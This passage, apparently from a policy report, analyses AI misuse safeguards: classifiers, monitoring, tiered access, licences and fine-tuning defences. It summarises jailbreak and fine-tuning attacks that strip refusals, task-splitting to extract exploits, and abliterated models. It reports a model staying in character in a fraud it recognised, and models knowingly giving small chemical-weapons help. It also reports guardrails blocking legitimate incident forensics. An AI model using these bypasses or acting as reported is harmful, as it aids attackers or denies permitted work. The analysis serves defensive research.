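The automated test of the later version avoids this problem because the team kept only prompts that had worked on a helpful-only model. In that test, refusal training alone stopped 14% of the attacks, and the system with classifiers stopped over 95%. Both tests used Claude 3.5 models, and refusal training may have improved since then. Still, attackers in both tests had tuned their prompts to defeat refusals, which stopped only about one in seven of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

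### A cheaper and stronger successor

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, aimed to reduce the compute this protection requires and to fix its weaknesses. Their main fix was an "exchange classifier", which evaluates each answer together with its prompt. The earlier output classifier evaluated only the answer, so it could miss harm that only the prompt made clear.

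Running such a classifier on every exchange takes a lot of compute, so the final system has two stages. First, a linear probe checks every exchange by taking a weighted sum of numbers the main model computes internally as it processes text. The developers train the weights to separate harmful exchanges from harmless ones. Since the model computes those numbers anyway, the probe adds almost no compute. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system then combines the two scores, giving 55% of the weight to the probe.

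The probe needed a different training method. A harmful answer and a harmless one may begin with the same words, and the 2025 formula would push the estimate for that shared opening towards 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues multiply the penalty at each position by a weight

*w*ₜ = exp(*z*ₜ/*τ*) / Σₛ exp(*z*ₛ/*τ*)

where *z*ₜ is the probe's score averaged over the last 16 tokens, the sum runs over all positions *s*, and *τ* controls how sharply the weight concentrates on the highest scores. An innocent opening with a low score gets almost no weight, so the probe can leave it alone. A confident false alarm in a harmless answer gets a lot of weight and incurs a heavy penalty.

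The probe's errors also overlapped less with the separate classifier's than two separate classifiers' errors did with each other. This makes the probe a better second layer than would be expected from its accuracy alone.

Human testers attacked four successive systems. Cunningham and colleagues counted a "high-risk vulnerability" whenever a single attack got the system to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

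| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Classifier computing cost (earlier system = 100) | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The savings in computing are large and well established. The gain in security from the final step is less certain, because the evidence for it is a single vulnerability found in about 1,736 hours of testing. If the final system had been no more secure than the earliest one in the table, testers would have found about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, but there would still have been about a 12% chance of finding one or none.

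Skilled attackers found universal jailbreaks for each of the first three systems in the table. Nobody in the final system's bounty programme found one, but nobody in the third system's programme did either, and outside experts later succeeded. A bounty programme that ends without a universal jailbreak is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

An attacker who gets past the classifiers may end up with a much weaker model. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two bypasses of the earlier classifiers to Claude Opus 4, its accuracy on a difficult science test fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. The difference between the two results suggests that better attacks could reduce accuracy less.

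### Tests from outside the company

Anthropic designed, ran and graded these tests itself. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) provides an independent but less reassuring check. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* records universal jailbreaks in every system the institute tested, but finding them became much harder for some models. The expert time needed to find a jailbreak for biological misuse grew 40-fold between two models released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. UKTN's *AI safeguards 'improving' but still 'vulnerable', report finds* (2025) describes this as an increase from minutes to several hours.

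A safeguard that takes an expert several hours to defeat may stop most novices and a large share of impatient experts, but it would not stop a funded team. AISI also found that protection varied between models and between kinds of harmful request, so the 40-fold figure can't be assumed to hold for a typical chatbot.

Those measurements predate the strongest current models, and there is little outside evidence about the newest safeguards. In October 2026 a UK minister said that AISI was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon and its safeguards. In September, AISI had written that no organisation outside the US had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

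AISI has published more recent results on what models can do with their safeguards disabled. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The network had no human defenders. OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the released model has stricter cyber safeguards, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, a Turkish news report.

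The experiment did not measure how well those safeguards work, but the more damage a successful attack could do, the more protection they have to provide.

### What Anthropic found in its own accounts

Laboratory tests can't show who attacks a hosted model in practice or what happens after suspicious use is flagged. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) described five cases in which customers had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic withheld the names of the people and institutions. The people were working scientists, and the company does not assert that they intended harm.

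In the case with the fullest record, in May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would make the chikungunya virus, which causes severe pain and fever, spread more easily and evade immunity better. The classifier had blocked every related exchange, but staff investigated further because the application presented the work as civilian while placing it at a military institute.

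A platform gave dozens of life-science researchers covert access to Claude from regions where Anthropic does not offer it. Anthropic banned the associated accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks that relayed the traffic, and informed governments and other affected AI companies. The operator returned within days and was using new subscriptions under new identities within weeks. The platform also used a competitor's more permissive model for requests that Claude would refuse.

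In this case, the classifier blocked help with the application and gave investigators their lead. The investigation then found a network that was not visible in any single conversation. Suspending accounts delayed the operator by only a few days, because the operator could get new ones.

A second researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models block that kind of work, so the researcher used only Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which were among its weakest. Anthropic judged that the researcher got mainly clerical help with study design and data analysis. The classifiers prevented whatever additional help a stronger model would have provided.

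In the other three cases, the classifiers stopped very little. A customer of another reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application in about an hour. The application was on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, and its stated aim was to weaken a virus. Two other researchers worked on venoms and toxins with possible medical uses. Anthropic says the classifier let most of the venom and toxin work through by design, because it is meant to keep novices from making known weapons. A stricter classifier would also have blocked people developing painkillers.

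Anthropic concluded that classifiers can't be the only safeguard for advanced biology, and that providers should let their most capable models help with advanced biology only for users they have verified as legitimate. It also wants providers to retain enough data to detect misuse. The chikungunya platform had sent some of its traffic through services that don't record content, so investigators had less to examine.

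Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, and a provider can report only the misuse it detects, so they don't show what share of misuse goes unnoticed. A broader search of 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic also analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. That count indicates how much work the monitoring team does, but it doesn't measure how much harm the team prevents, since some of the banned users may have returned or moved elsewhere.

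### What trained values add when nobody can change the weights

Developers write classifiers for particular harms, and most possible harms have none. A model's trained values can apply to any harm, including ones nobody anticipated. One group linked to Iran asked Claude for help with malware and with phishing pages aimed at people inside the country, and Claude refused nine out of ten of its openly malicious requests. Most people who misuse a chatbot on impulse probably ask just as bluntly. If so, refusals prevent more everyday harm than tests with expert attackers suggest.

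A model's values can also lead it to consider context. For example, a user might describe a quarrel with a neighbour and later ask which garden chemicals are dangerous to dogs. A chemical weapons classifier isn't designed to flag either message, but a model trained to avoid assisting with harm may connect the two.

The same ability matters when a model works as an agent on a long task. Each command may look harmless when a filter checks it separately, but the model can see the user's instructions and its own earlier steps, so it can stop when a harmful purpose becomes clear.

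How reliably models do this is much less certain. Anthropic's risk assessment of February 2026 found that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were more open to misuse in some computer-use tests. In some instances they knowingly gave small amounts of help towards chemical weapons, as Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reported. Anthropic considered the risk low but not negligible. The failures occurred in agent tasks, where a model's own values would be most useful because filters cover so little.

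Some prompts also get past a model's trained values, as the 14% figures and AISI's universal jailbreaks show. Claude's safeguards became less consistent when the malware group spread its work over later, smaller sessions. Context can mislead a model too. Claude wrote much of the code that the chikungunya platform used to send biology questions to more permissive models, because the developer had presented the job as a way to reduce unnecessary refusals.

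A model can apply its values only to what it sees, and some schemes are visible only across many conversations. A Chinese app studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps, who exchanged messages with at least 25,000 real users in two weeks of April 2026. The studio's instructions looked like ordinary role-play, and no single conversation revealed the fraud. In a few sampled exchanges, Claude identified the harm in its written reasoning but stayed in character anyway. Better values might have prevented those messages, but discovering the whole operation required someone who could compare accounts.

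These cases concern how well values generalise, or how reliably a disposition learned from one set of examples applies to new situations. Whether values survive further training is a separate property. Suppose one model avoids helping with almost any serious harm, but a hundred training examples would erase that disposition. A second model reliably refuses only questions about nerve agents, but no practical amount of training can remove that refusal. The first model is clearly safer for a chat service, because users can't train it.

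Resistance to fine-tuning therefore adds almost nothing against a chat user. It would matter if someone stole the weights. Training for it might also make a model harder to jailbreak, but developers can test and improve jailbreak resistance directly. A developer with a limited budget for a chat-only model should spend it on training values that generalise.

### Knowledge removal in a chat service

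Knowledge removal has an advantage over both refusals and classifiers here. If a developer has really kept a dangerous procedure out of a model's weights, no prompt can extract it, even one that successfully jailbreaks the model.

Removing knowledge from a model withholds it from vaccine researchers as well as attackers. The venom and toxin cases show how much legitimate work this could affect, since a model without the knowledge to help redesign a toxin would probably also be unable to help design some medicines. With a classifier, the provider can block a subject for the general public and turn the classifier off for verified specialists. To do the same with knowledge removal, the provider would have to maintain a second model.

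For a chat service, knowledge removal therefore makes most sense as a second barrier behind the classifiers, for narrow information with few legitimate uses. Its load is hard to estimate. If the classifiers let through 0.5% of attacks and knowledge removal made 70% (an invented figure) of those useless, the success rate would fall to 0.15%. Knowledge removal's load would be 0.35 percentage points, and the classifiers' load would still be several times larger.

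### Ranking the loads

The order depends mainly on whether the provider has built a classifier for the specific harm. The table applies to a service that has all of these safeguards and an attacker who has no equally capable model elsewhere.

| Safeguard | Load where a classifier covers the harm | Load for other harms |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers | Highest | None |
| Monitoring and suspension | Second | Second |
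| Knowledge removal | Third | None, unless the developer removed that subject |
| Trained refusals and values that generalise | Fourth | Highest |
| Resistance of values to fine-tuning | Close to zero | Close to zero |

The evidence for ranking classifiers first is strong, because removing them raised the success rate of attacks 28-fold in one test and at least 17-fold in another. Monitoring ranks second because the testers needed a great many attempts, and suspensions would have stopped most people before they made that many. The rank of knowledge removal is closer to a guess, since it rests on an invented miss rate.

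The order of monitoring and the model's values in the last column could be reversed. The model's values probably prevent more harm from the many people who ask bluntly and give up after a refusal, while monitoring matters more against the few who organise their work to avoid refusals. If those few cause most of the damage, as they may in hacking and large-scale fraud, monitoring should come first.

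## Usage policies and identity checks: what they can enforce in each mode

A penetration tester, whom a company pays to break into its systems, may send a model the same request as a criminal. A classifier whose only input is the conversation has to treat the two alike. Providers therefore also set rules about what users may do, and some check who their users are. These measures have four functions, and publishing a model's weights affects each one differently.

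### Forbidding, excluding, attributing and revoking

Forbidding a use means stating in the terms of service or a licence that it is not allowed. Excluding someone means refusing them access before they start. Attributing misuse means connecting it to the person or organisation responsible, and revoking access means ending it for someone who already has it.

Suppose a customer uses a hosted model to write ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The usage policy already forbade this, and an identity check might have kept the customer out. If it didn't, the provider can use its account records to trace the ransomware to an account, then close that account. The provider can't ban the right account without tracing the ransomware to it, and can't keep the customer from returning without an identity check.

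A prohibition achieves little by itself. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a 2025 Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, who suspected or had evidence in 69% of their organisations that employees were using public AI tools the employer had prohibited. An anonymous attacker has much less reason to obey a policy than those employees, who had jobs to lose.

| Function | Chat-only access | Fine-tuning API | Open weights |
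|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidding | Terms of service | Terms of service, which can also cover training data | Licence |
| Excluding | Provider can refuse or limit an account | Provider can require further checks before allowing training | Possible at the first download, until a recipient shares the file |
| Attributing | Records link use to an account | Records also link each customised model to an account | Developer sees no private use; a host can see its own customers' use |
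| Revoking | Provider can close an account or withdraw the model | Provider can also withdraw a customised model | Developer can end the legal permission, but the copy still works |

A provider can revoke access to a whole model and restore it later. Anthropic announced in its *Newsroom* that Claude Fable 5 would return to users worldwide on 1 July 2026.

### Tiered access to hosted models

Under tiered access, verified users face fewer restrictions than the general public. The provider can exclude people from the less restricted version, and can still attribute misuse to specific users and revoke their access.

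In September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which have identical weights, according to its *System Card* (2026). Fable is available to the general public and has extra safeguards that block some work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos relaxes some of those safeguards for vetted people and organisations. Anthropic had used the same arrangement in June for Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

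The usage policy determines what the extra safeguards block. Anthropic's cyber policy distinguishes prohibited uses, high-risk "dual-use" work that could help either attackers or defenders, and benign work. For the general public, Fable's classifiers block both prohibited and high-risk dual-use work. Users may ask Fable to look for vulnerabilities in source code, the human-readable text of a program, but not in compiled programs, because defenders usually have the source code and attackers often lack it. Fable also doesn't develop exploits, which are working attacks on a vulnerability.

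Verification covers only one subject at a time. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes a life sciences programme whose members can use Mythos for professional research while all its other safeguards remain in place, so a verified biologist gets no extra help with hacking. A separate cyber programme relaxes the cyber safeguards on some of Anthropic's other models, and Anthropic plans to add Mythos. Anthropic also gives all its Enterprise customers indirect access to Mythos's abilities through a product that scans a company's code and suggests patches for a person to review.

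OpenAI restricts GPT-6 Astra in a similar way. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the model can find unknown security flaws and develop exploits for them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. The public version reviews code and patches flaws but refuses to write even a proof-of-concept exploit, according to the blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026). A small group of testers got fuller access first. Fortune (2026) reports that the group includes the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, and that OpenAI declined to name the organisations.

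OpenAI plans to widen this access through Daybreak, its programme for cyber defenders. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved users general-purpose models without the usual system-level guardrails on cyber requests. Daybreak Red gives them models trained specifically for security work, which refuse less often.

Account checks can also lead to tighter restrictions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes training Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users whom OpenAI has flagged as potentially high-risk. This weight-level safeguard depends on an access-level one, so if OpenAI stopped assessing accounts, Astra would refuse fewer requests from those users.

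### One set of weights under two sets of rules

Fable and Mythos have the same weights, so any difference in what users can get from them must come from the safeguards around the model. Comparing them is therefore close to testing one model with and without those safeguards. Results are harder to interpret when two models also differ in training, because either difference could explain them.

With its safeguards off, Mythos produced a working exploit in 245 of 250 attempts on a test of known flaws in the Firefox browser, which Anthropic ran without some of the browser's usual defences. Anthropic did not report cyber scores for Fable because the classifiers triggered consistently on all the cyber capability tests. On most of Anthropic's services, flagged requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so Fable's users get roughly what Opus 4.8 would give them on such tasks. The safeguards'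 effect is therefore the difference between Mythos 5.1 and Opus 4.8, which is smaller than the difference between Mythos and no model.

The capability tests did not disguise their purpose, whereas a real attacker would. Trajectory Labs, a company that Anthropic hired to attack Fable's safeguards, spent about 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests. It never got a complete working exploit from Fable alone. In four sessions, its testers did produce one by splitting the job into requests that looked harmless and using a weaker model for the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have achieved about as much unaided, though it reports no test of this. If that's right, the safeguards provide substantial protection against attackers with limited time. Seventy-four hours of testing is too little to predict how a well-funded team would fare.

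By contrast, when OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, on an internal set of advanced cyber requests, the model's own refusals stopped nearly all of them, even without access-level guardrails. Sol completed 1.5% of the requests with the guardrails in place and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue access, which removes them. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol that OpenAI had trained further for Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%. Sol was capable of this kind of work, since with Blue access it did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber on a standard benchmark of turning browser flaws into exploits.

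A verification programme that lifts only the outer guardrails may therefore give a penetration tester almost no extra help. The guardrails probably matter more against prompts that get past the refusals. The comparison with GPT-5.6-Cyber is also harder to interpret than the one between Fable and Mythos, because the extra training changed GPT-5.6-Cyber's skills as well as its refusals. *Path to Astra* doesn't state whether the public and Daybreak versions of Astra have the same weights, so the difference between them can't be attributed to access-level safeguards alone.

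### The protective load of the identity check

Comparing Fable with Mythos measures the safeguards that verification relaxes, but not the verification itself. The load of an identity check also depends on how often attackers pass it. If *q* is the probability that an attacker passes, *a* the chance of success with the public version, and *b* the chance with the less restricted version, the overall chance of success is

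*R* = (1 − *q*)*a* + *qb*

With invented values of 0.02 for *a*, 0.40 for *b* and 0.05 for *q*, the attacker's overall chance is 0.039. If the provider dropped the check and gave everyone the less restricted version, that chance would rise to 0.40, so the check's load is the difference, 0.361.

A provider could also give everyone the restricted version, which would lower the attacker's chance to 0.02. Tiered access almost doubles that risk but lets defenders work. About half of the risk under tiered access comes from the 5% of attackers who pass the check, so even a 5% error rate can matter as much as all the jailbreaks of the restricted version. These figures assume that every attacker applies for verification and that nobody notices the misuse afterwards. In practice, many attackers would not apply, and monitoring would catch some of those who got in.

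### What verification requires and whom it keeps out

For Daybreak, OpenAI uses identity verification, account security, monitoring, limits on approved uses and legal attestations, which are formal statements that an applicant must vouch for. Since 1 September 2026 it has also required individual members to use hardware security keys, physical devices that stop someone from logging in with only a stolen password. The keys help keep intruders out, and they also help show who was responsible for misuse, because an account's records would be poor evidence of who did what if anyone with a leaked password could use it.

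Neither OpenAI's Daybreak announcement nor Anthropic's launch post reports how many impostors were approved or how many legitimate applicants were rejected. Both *q* and the burden of verification on honest users are therefore unknown.

There is more evidence about how legitimate users fare without special access. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had faced high refusal rates from the leading models. Hugging Face had this problem after OpenAI's agents broke into its servers in July 2026. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Claude's guardrails misclassified Hugging Face's attempts to reverse-engineer the attack as an attempted exploit and blocked them. Hugging Face used open-weight models to help with the investigation instead.

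Anthropic has since made its classifiers less restrictive. According to Anthropic, users of its coding tool can expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cyber safeguards, and the biology safeguards now trigger 85% less often on harmless elementary biology and medical questions. Anthropic's post doesn't give the earlier rates, so these figures don't show how many legitimate requests Fable still blocks. Part of the reduction in cyber interventions comes from a policy change that lets Fable look for vulnerabilities in source code, rather than from better classifiers. OpenAI warns that Astra's checks may sometimes interrupt work that doesn't appear directly related to cybersecurity.

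Verification can also make access unequal. Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations at launch, although Anthropic said it was working with the US government to extend access abroad. A hospital outside the US could face the same attackers as an American hospital but lack the tools available to it. Through *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, OpenAI is committing $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for organisations that protect essential services, in the US and internationally. Applicants still need OpenAI's approval.

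It is debatable whether a company should decide which applicants get access. Fortune reports that OpenAI regards sales for defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue, so it has a commercial reason to approve applicants as well as a safety reason to reject them. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* proposes that regulators or national AI safety institutes administer access instead. This would reduce the commercial conflict of interest, but governments might favour their own citizens and allies, and foreign defenders could still be left out.

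Attribution also reduces privacy, because a provider needs records to investigate misuse and customers may not want them kept. For business customers, Anthropic is introducing a system that stores conversation data in the customer's own cloud account and, by default, leaves any human review to the customer. At a bank, for example, this protects confidential files and may work well when one employee misuses the model. But if the bank's management is responsible, the people under suspicion control the review. Until the new system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.1 under an agreement that Anthropic retains none of their data.

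### False accounts and insiders

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another to copy its abilities. According to Anthropic, people who distil advanced models often do so on an industrial scale, with thousands of fake accounts. Banning one account barely affects such an operation, so the provider has to recognise that apparently separate customers are working together and then stop them from registering again.

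With Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped customers with new API accounts from editing earlier parts of a conversation while preserving the record of Claude's reasoning, which distillers had done to extract that reasoning. This restriction doesn't depend on knowing who the customer is, so it would work even against someone who passed an identity check with forged documents. Accounts opened before the launch are exempt for now, which may make them more valuable to distillers. Anthropic plans to apply the change to all users with future models.

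Identity checks don't stop insiders either, because an insider is the person the provider approved and has a valid hardware key. Public evidence of such failures is thin. *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* recounts that members of a Discord chat group reached a restricted Anthropic model by guessing its web address, with help from a contractor's access. The post is a second-hand account of a single case, so it can't show how common the problem is, but it illustrates that a vetted organisation's suppliers can also gain access.

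Verifying a person also doesn't show that all their work is legitimate. A qualified penetration tester might claim permission to attack a network whose owner never gave it. The model is unreliable at assessing such claims. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 did. A provider that relaxes its safeguards for verified users therefore has to keep monitoring what they do, and ask for evidence of permission when a target looks suspicious.

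### Licences, gated downloads and hosting platforms

An open-weight licence can forbid everything that a hosted model's terms of service forbid. To control who can get a model, *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* suggests hosted access or downloads limited to approved people for models of substantial but not leading capability. It also suggests keeping the weights of the most capable models off public download.

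Misuse becomes harder to attribute after someone downloads the weights. One person may fine-tune the model, another may merge it with a second model, and a third may upload the result under a new name. Even if the developer knows who made the first copy, that person may have nothing to do with the eventual misuse.

Hosting platforms have more control than developers over public distribution. A platform can set content rules, delete a listing and close the uploader's account, but it loses control of a model once someone downloads it. Enforcing the rules is also a very large task, since Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, according to a study that Gomes cites.

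Models without refusals are still easy to find on Hugging Face. CBS News reported that the platform listed more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated", a name for models whose refusals someone has removed. Whatever content rules apply to these models evidently haven't kept them off the platform. Deleting the listings could still prevent some impulsive misuse.

### Does a licence matter if nobody monitors use?

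A sceptic can argue that an open-weight licence offers only a legal remedy. The developer has to discover a violation, identify the violator and go to court, and it has no way to begin if someone runs the model privately. Even a successful lawsuit comes after the harm. The licence also gives practically no protection against someone willing to risk prison by building a weapon, because that person is unlikely to worry about breaching it.

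Companies have more reason to comply, because they have known addresses, assets and lawyers. Gomes argues that legal responsibility applies most clearly to platforms that host unauthorised deployments and to those who deploy modified models, who can face product liability in the European Union. But Gomes concedes that liability does little about non-commercial misuse.

This reply is partly right, but most of the duties it describes come from legislation and would exist without a licence. The licence contributes only what the law doesn't already provide. It can forbid uses that the law allows, give the developer grounds to act against a company, and give a host a simple reason to remove a model.

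A licence could also cover a gap in the law. Under European Commission guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's obligations only if the modification is significant. On Gomes's reading, removing a model's refusals takes too little computing power to count as significant. A licence that forbids removing them may be one of the few rules that apply directly to someone who does so and publishes the modified model, provided that the developer can identify that person and is willing to sue.

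The licence therefore prevents some kinds of misuse more than others. A business selling an app that makes sexual images of real people needs customers, a payment service and usually a commercial host, and pressure on any of them can hurt it. Someone who makes the same images at home needs none of these, so the same pressure doesn't work on them.

Gomes's broader objection, which applies to restrictions on access in general, is that if legitimate users can't get what they need from monitored services, some will move to places where nobody monitors them, as Hugging Face's investigators did when they turned to open-weight models. Suspicious users move too, as the biology platform did when it sent a more permissive competitor the requests that Claude had refused.

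Gomes proposes adding controls to the chips that run models. Chips with these controls could verify what software they were running and limit large jobs that lacked approval. This could restore some ability to trace use and revoke access even for open weights, but not on the many older chips that would remain in use. The checks would also raise civil liberties concerns.

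## Fine-tuning APIs: when customers change weights they do not hold

A law firm that fine-tunes a hosted model on its own letters changes the model's weights but never receives them. The provider receives the letters, runs the training, keeps the new weights and uses them to answer the firm's later requests. The firm can change how the model tends to behave, including what it refuses, much as it could with a downloaded model. But the provider can still check who the firm is, inspect its data, test the fine-tuned model, filter the model's outputs and shut it down.

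An attacker who signs up as a customer can choose the data and start a training job but can't change the training procedure (*Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, 2026). According to *Surgery* (2026), the provider is fully responsible for the customised model's safety because it hosts the model.

In supervised fine-tuning, the customer supplies prompts together with the answers it wants. Training then searches for a change in the weights, Δ*θ*, that minimises

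*L*(Δ*θ*) = −Σᵢ log *p*(*a*ᵢ | *s*ᵢ, *u*ᵢ; *θ* + Δ*θ*)

*θ* is the original weights, *u*ᵢ is a prompt, *s*ᵢ is the standing instructions that precede it, and *a*ᵢ is the wanted answer. *L* falls as the wanted answers become more probable. The formula does not reward the model for keeping its refusals, so they last only if the new weights happen to preserve them.

In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer supplies a grader instead of target answers. According to OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, the service generates several answers to each prompt, scores them with the grader and adjusts the weights to make higher-scoring answers more likely.

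### How ten examples undid GPT-3.5's refusals

OpenAI began offering fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) measured how fine-tuning through this service could affect the model's refusals. They trained it on 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The only training setting they could control was the number of epochs, or passes through the data. For comparison, they ran the same test on Llama-2-7b-Chat, a small open-weight model from Meta.

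They then gave each model 330 other harmful requests, 30 in each of 11 categories drawn from OpenAI's and Meta's usage policies. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The harmfulness rate in the table is the share of answers that scored 5.

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
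| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| Alpaca (ordinary data) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (ordinary data) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on the ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20. None of the test requests appeared in the training data, so the examples had changed the model's general disposition rather than taught it answers to particular questions. The invented miss rate of 0.9 used earlier for trained refusals in this mode is close to what Qi and colleagues measured.

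Alpaca and Dolly are public collections of everyday instructions and answers, similar to what an honest customer might upload. Fine-tuning on them did much less damage than fine-tuning on the harmful examples, but GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate still rose more than fivefold after training on either one. The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own standing instructions.

Both models are now old, and OpenAI received the results before publication, so the figures don't show how easily anyone could repeat the attack today. In a policy brief, Stanford HAI, a research institute, called customer fine-tuning fundamentally at odds with the original models' guardrails. That fairly describes what happened to the refusals, but the provider has other safeguards that it can apply before, during and after the training.

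### Who may train

The provider can first limit who gets to train a model. In August 2024, OpenAI let developers on every paid tier fine-tune GPT-4o (*Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o*, 2024). Access to newer models is sometimes narrower. In May 2026, Microsoft listed reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 as "gated", meaning customers need approval to use it.

A check at this stage applies to the organisation that trains the model. If that organisation then puts the model into a public chatbot, the chatbot's users may never face a check. Approving only reputable companies keeps out many malicious trainers, but it doesn't stop users from misusing a model whose safeguards a reputable company has accidentally weakened.

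### Screening the data

Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, which covers GPT-4o and GPT-4, describes an automatic check that runs before training begins. It screens the training data for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If harmful content exceeds a set severity, the job fails and the customer learns which categories caused the failure. Customers can't change the thresholds.

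How much harmful training data a screen catches depends heavily on the tool. When Qi and colleagues tested several tools on their 100 harmful examples, OpenAI's general moderation tool flagged 17% of the requests and 21% of the answers, and the screen on OpenAI's fine-tuning service flagged nothing. GPT-4, asked to rate the same examples, gave all 100 the highest harmfulness score. OpenAI could therefore have caught this attack in 2023 with a model it already had.

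A better screen would not have been enough, though. Qi and colleagues also wrote ten examples that none of the tools flagged, GPT-4 included, and training on them raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 0% to 87.3%. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that research in 2024 and 2025 found more generally that screening examples one by one is insufficient.

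Fine-tuning can make a model harmful even when no single training example is harmful. The Alpaca result shows that this can happen without an attacker. A screen could correctly pass every example in the dataset, and the trained model would still comply with far more harmful requests than before. Whether a dataset is safe to train on depends on how all its examples together affect a particular model, which nobody can determine by checking each example separately.

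Reinforcement fine-tuning makes screening harder still, because the customer uploads no answers. The provider has to judge which answers the grader will reward.

Screening can also cause problems for honest customers. In the OpenAI forum thread *Fine-tuning blocked*, a developer complained that OpenAI had rejected clean training files as unsafe without explaining why. Nobody outside the company can check the files, and a few complaints aren't enough to estimate an error rate. Screening also means inspecting data that a customer may regard as confidential. Microsoft runs its checks in a private workspace for each customer and keeps only the result, which protects the law firm's letters but leaves investigators with less to examine if someone later discovers misuse.

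In the invented figures used earlier, data moderation had a protective load of only 0.0135, because the classifiers stopped most attempts anyway. If no classifier covered the harm, the load of data moderation would be 0.27, or 20 times as high. Data moderation therefore matters most for the many harms that classifiers don't cover.

### Limits on the training itself

The provider runs the training, so it can add its own data. The simplest method is to mix in safety examples, which pair harmful requests with refusals. The training then has to make these refusals more probable, as well as the customer's answers. Qi and colleagues tried this with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

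| Customer's data | Safety examples added | Harmfulness rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 0 | 91.8% |
| | 10 | 72.1% |
| | 50 | 26.4% |
| | 100 | 23.0% |
| Alpaca | 0 | 31.8% |
| | 250 | 21.8% |
| | 500 | 19.7% |
| | 1,000 | 22.1% |

The added examples helped in every case but never restored the original rate. With Alpaca, increasing them from 500 to 1,000 did not help further. The results for the harmful data may also overstate the benefit, because an attacker who expects added safety examples can prepare for them.

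A provider can also restrict how far the weights move. One standard way is to add a penalty to the training formula:

*L*(Δ*θ*) + *λ*‖Δ*θ*‖²

The second term grows with the size of the change, and *λ* sets how much that term counts. A high *λ* keeps the model close to the original, including its refusals, but may also stop it from learning the customer's task. The provider can get a similar effect by controlling the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 on Alpaca with a higher learning rate and smaller batches of examples, its safety generally declined further. A customer who controls these settings could therefore damage the model's safety through simple carelessness.

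More recent defences harden the model before any customer trains it. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) explains the appeal. Once a customised model has deteriorated, the provider may not know which examples were responsible or whether the customer will train it again on different data. Hardening needs no access to the customer's data and adds no computation when the model is in use. In the paper's tests, a method called VaccineBooster produced the safest text, scoring 0.315 on OpenAI's moderation tool (lower is safer). That score measures how harmful the text is, not how often the model refuses.

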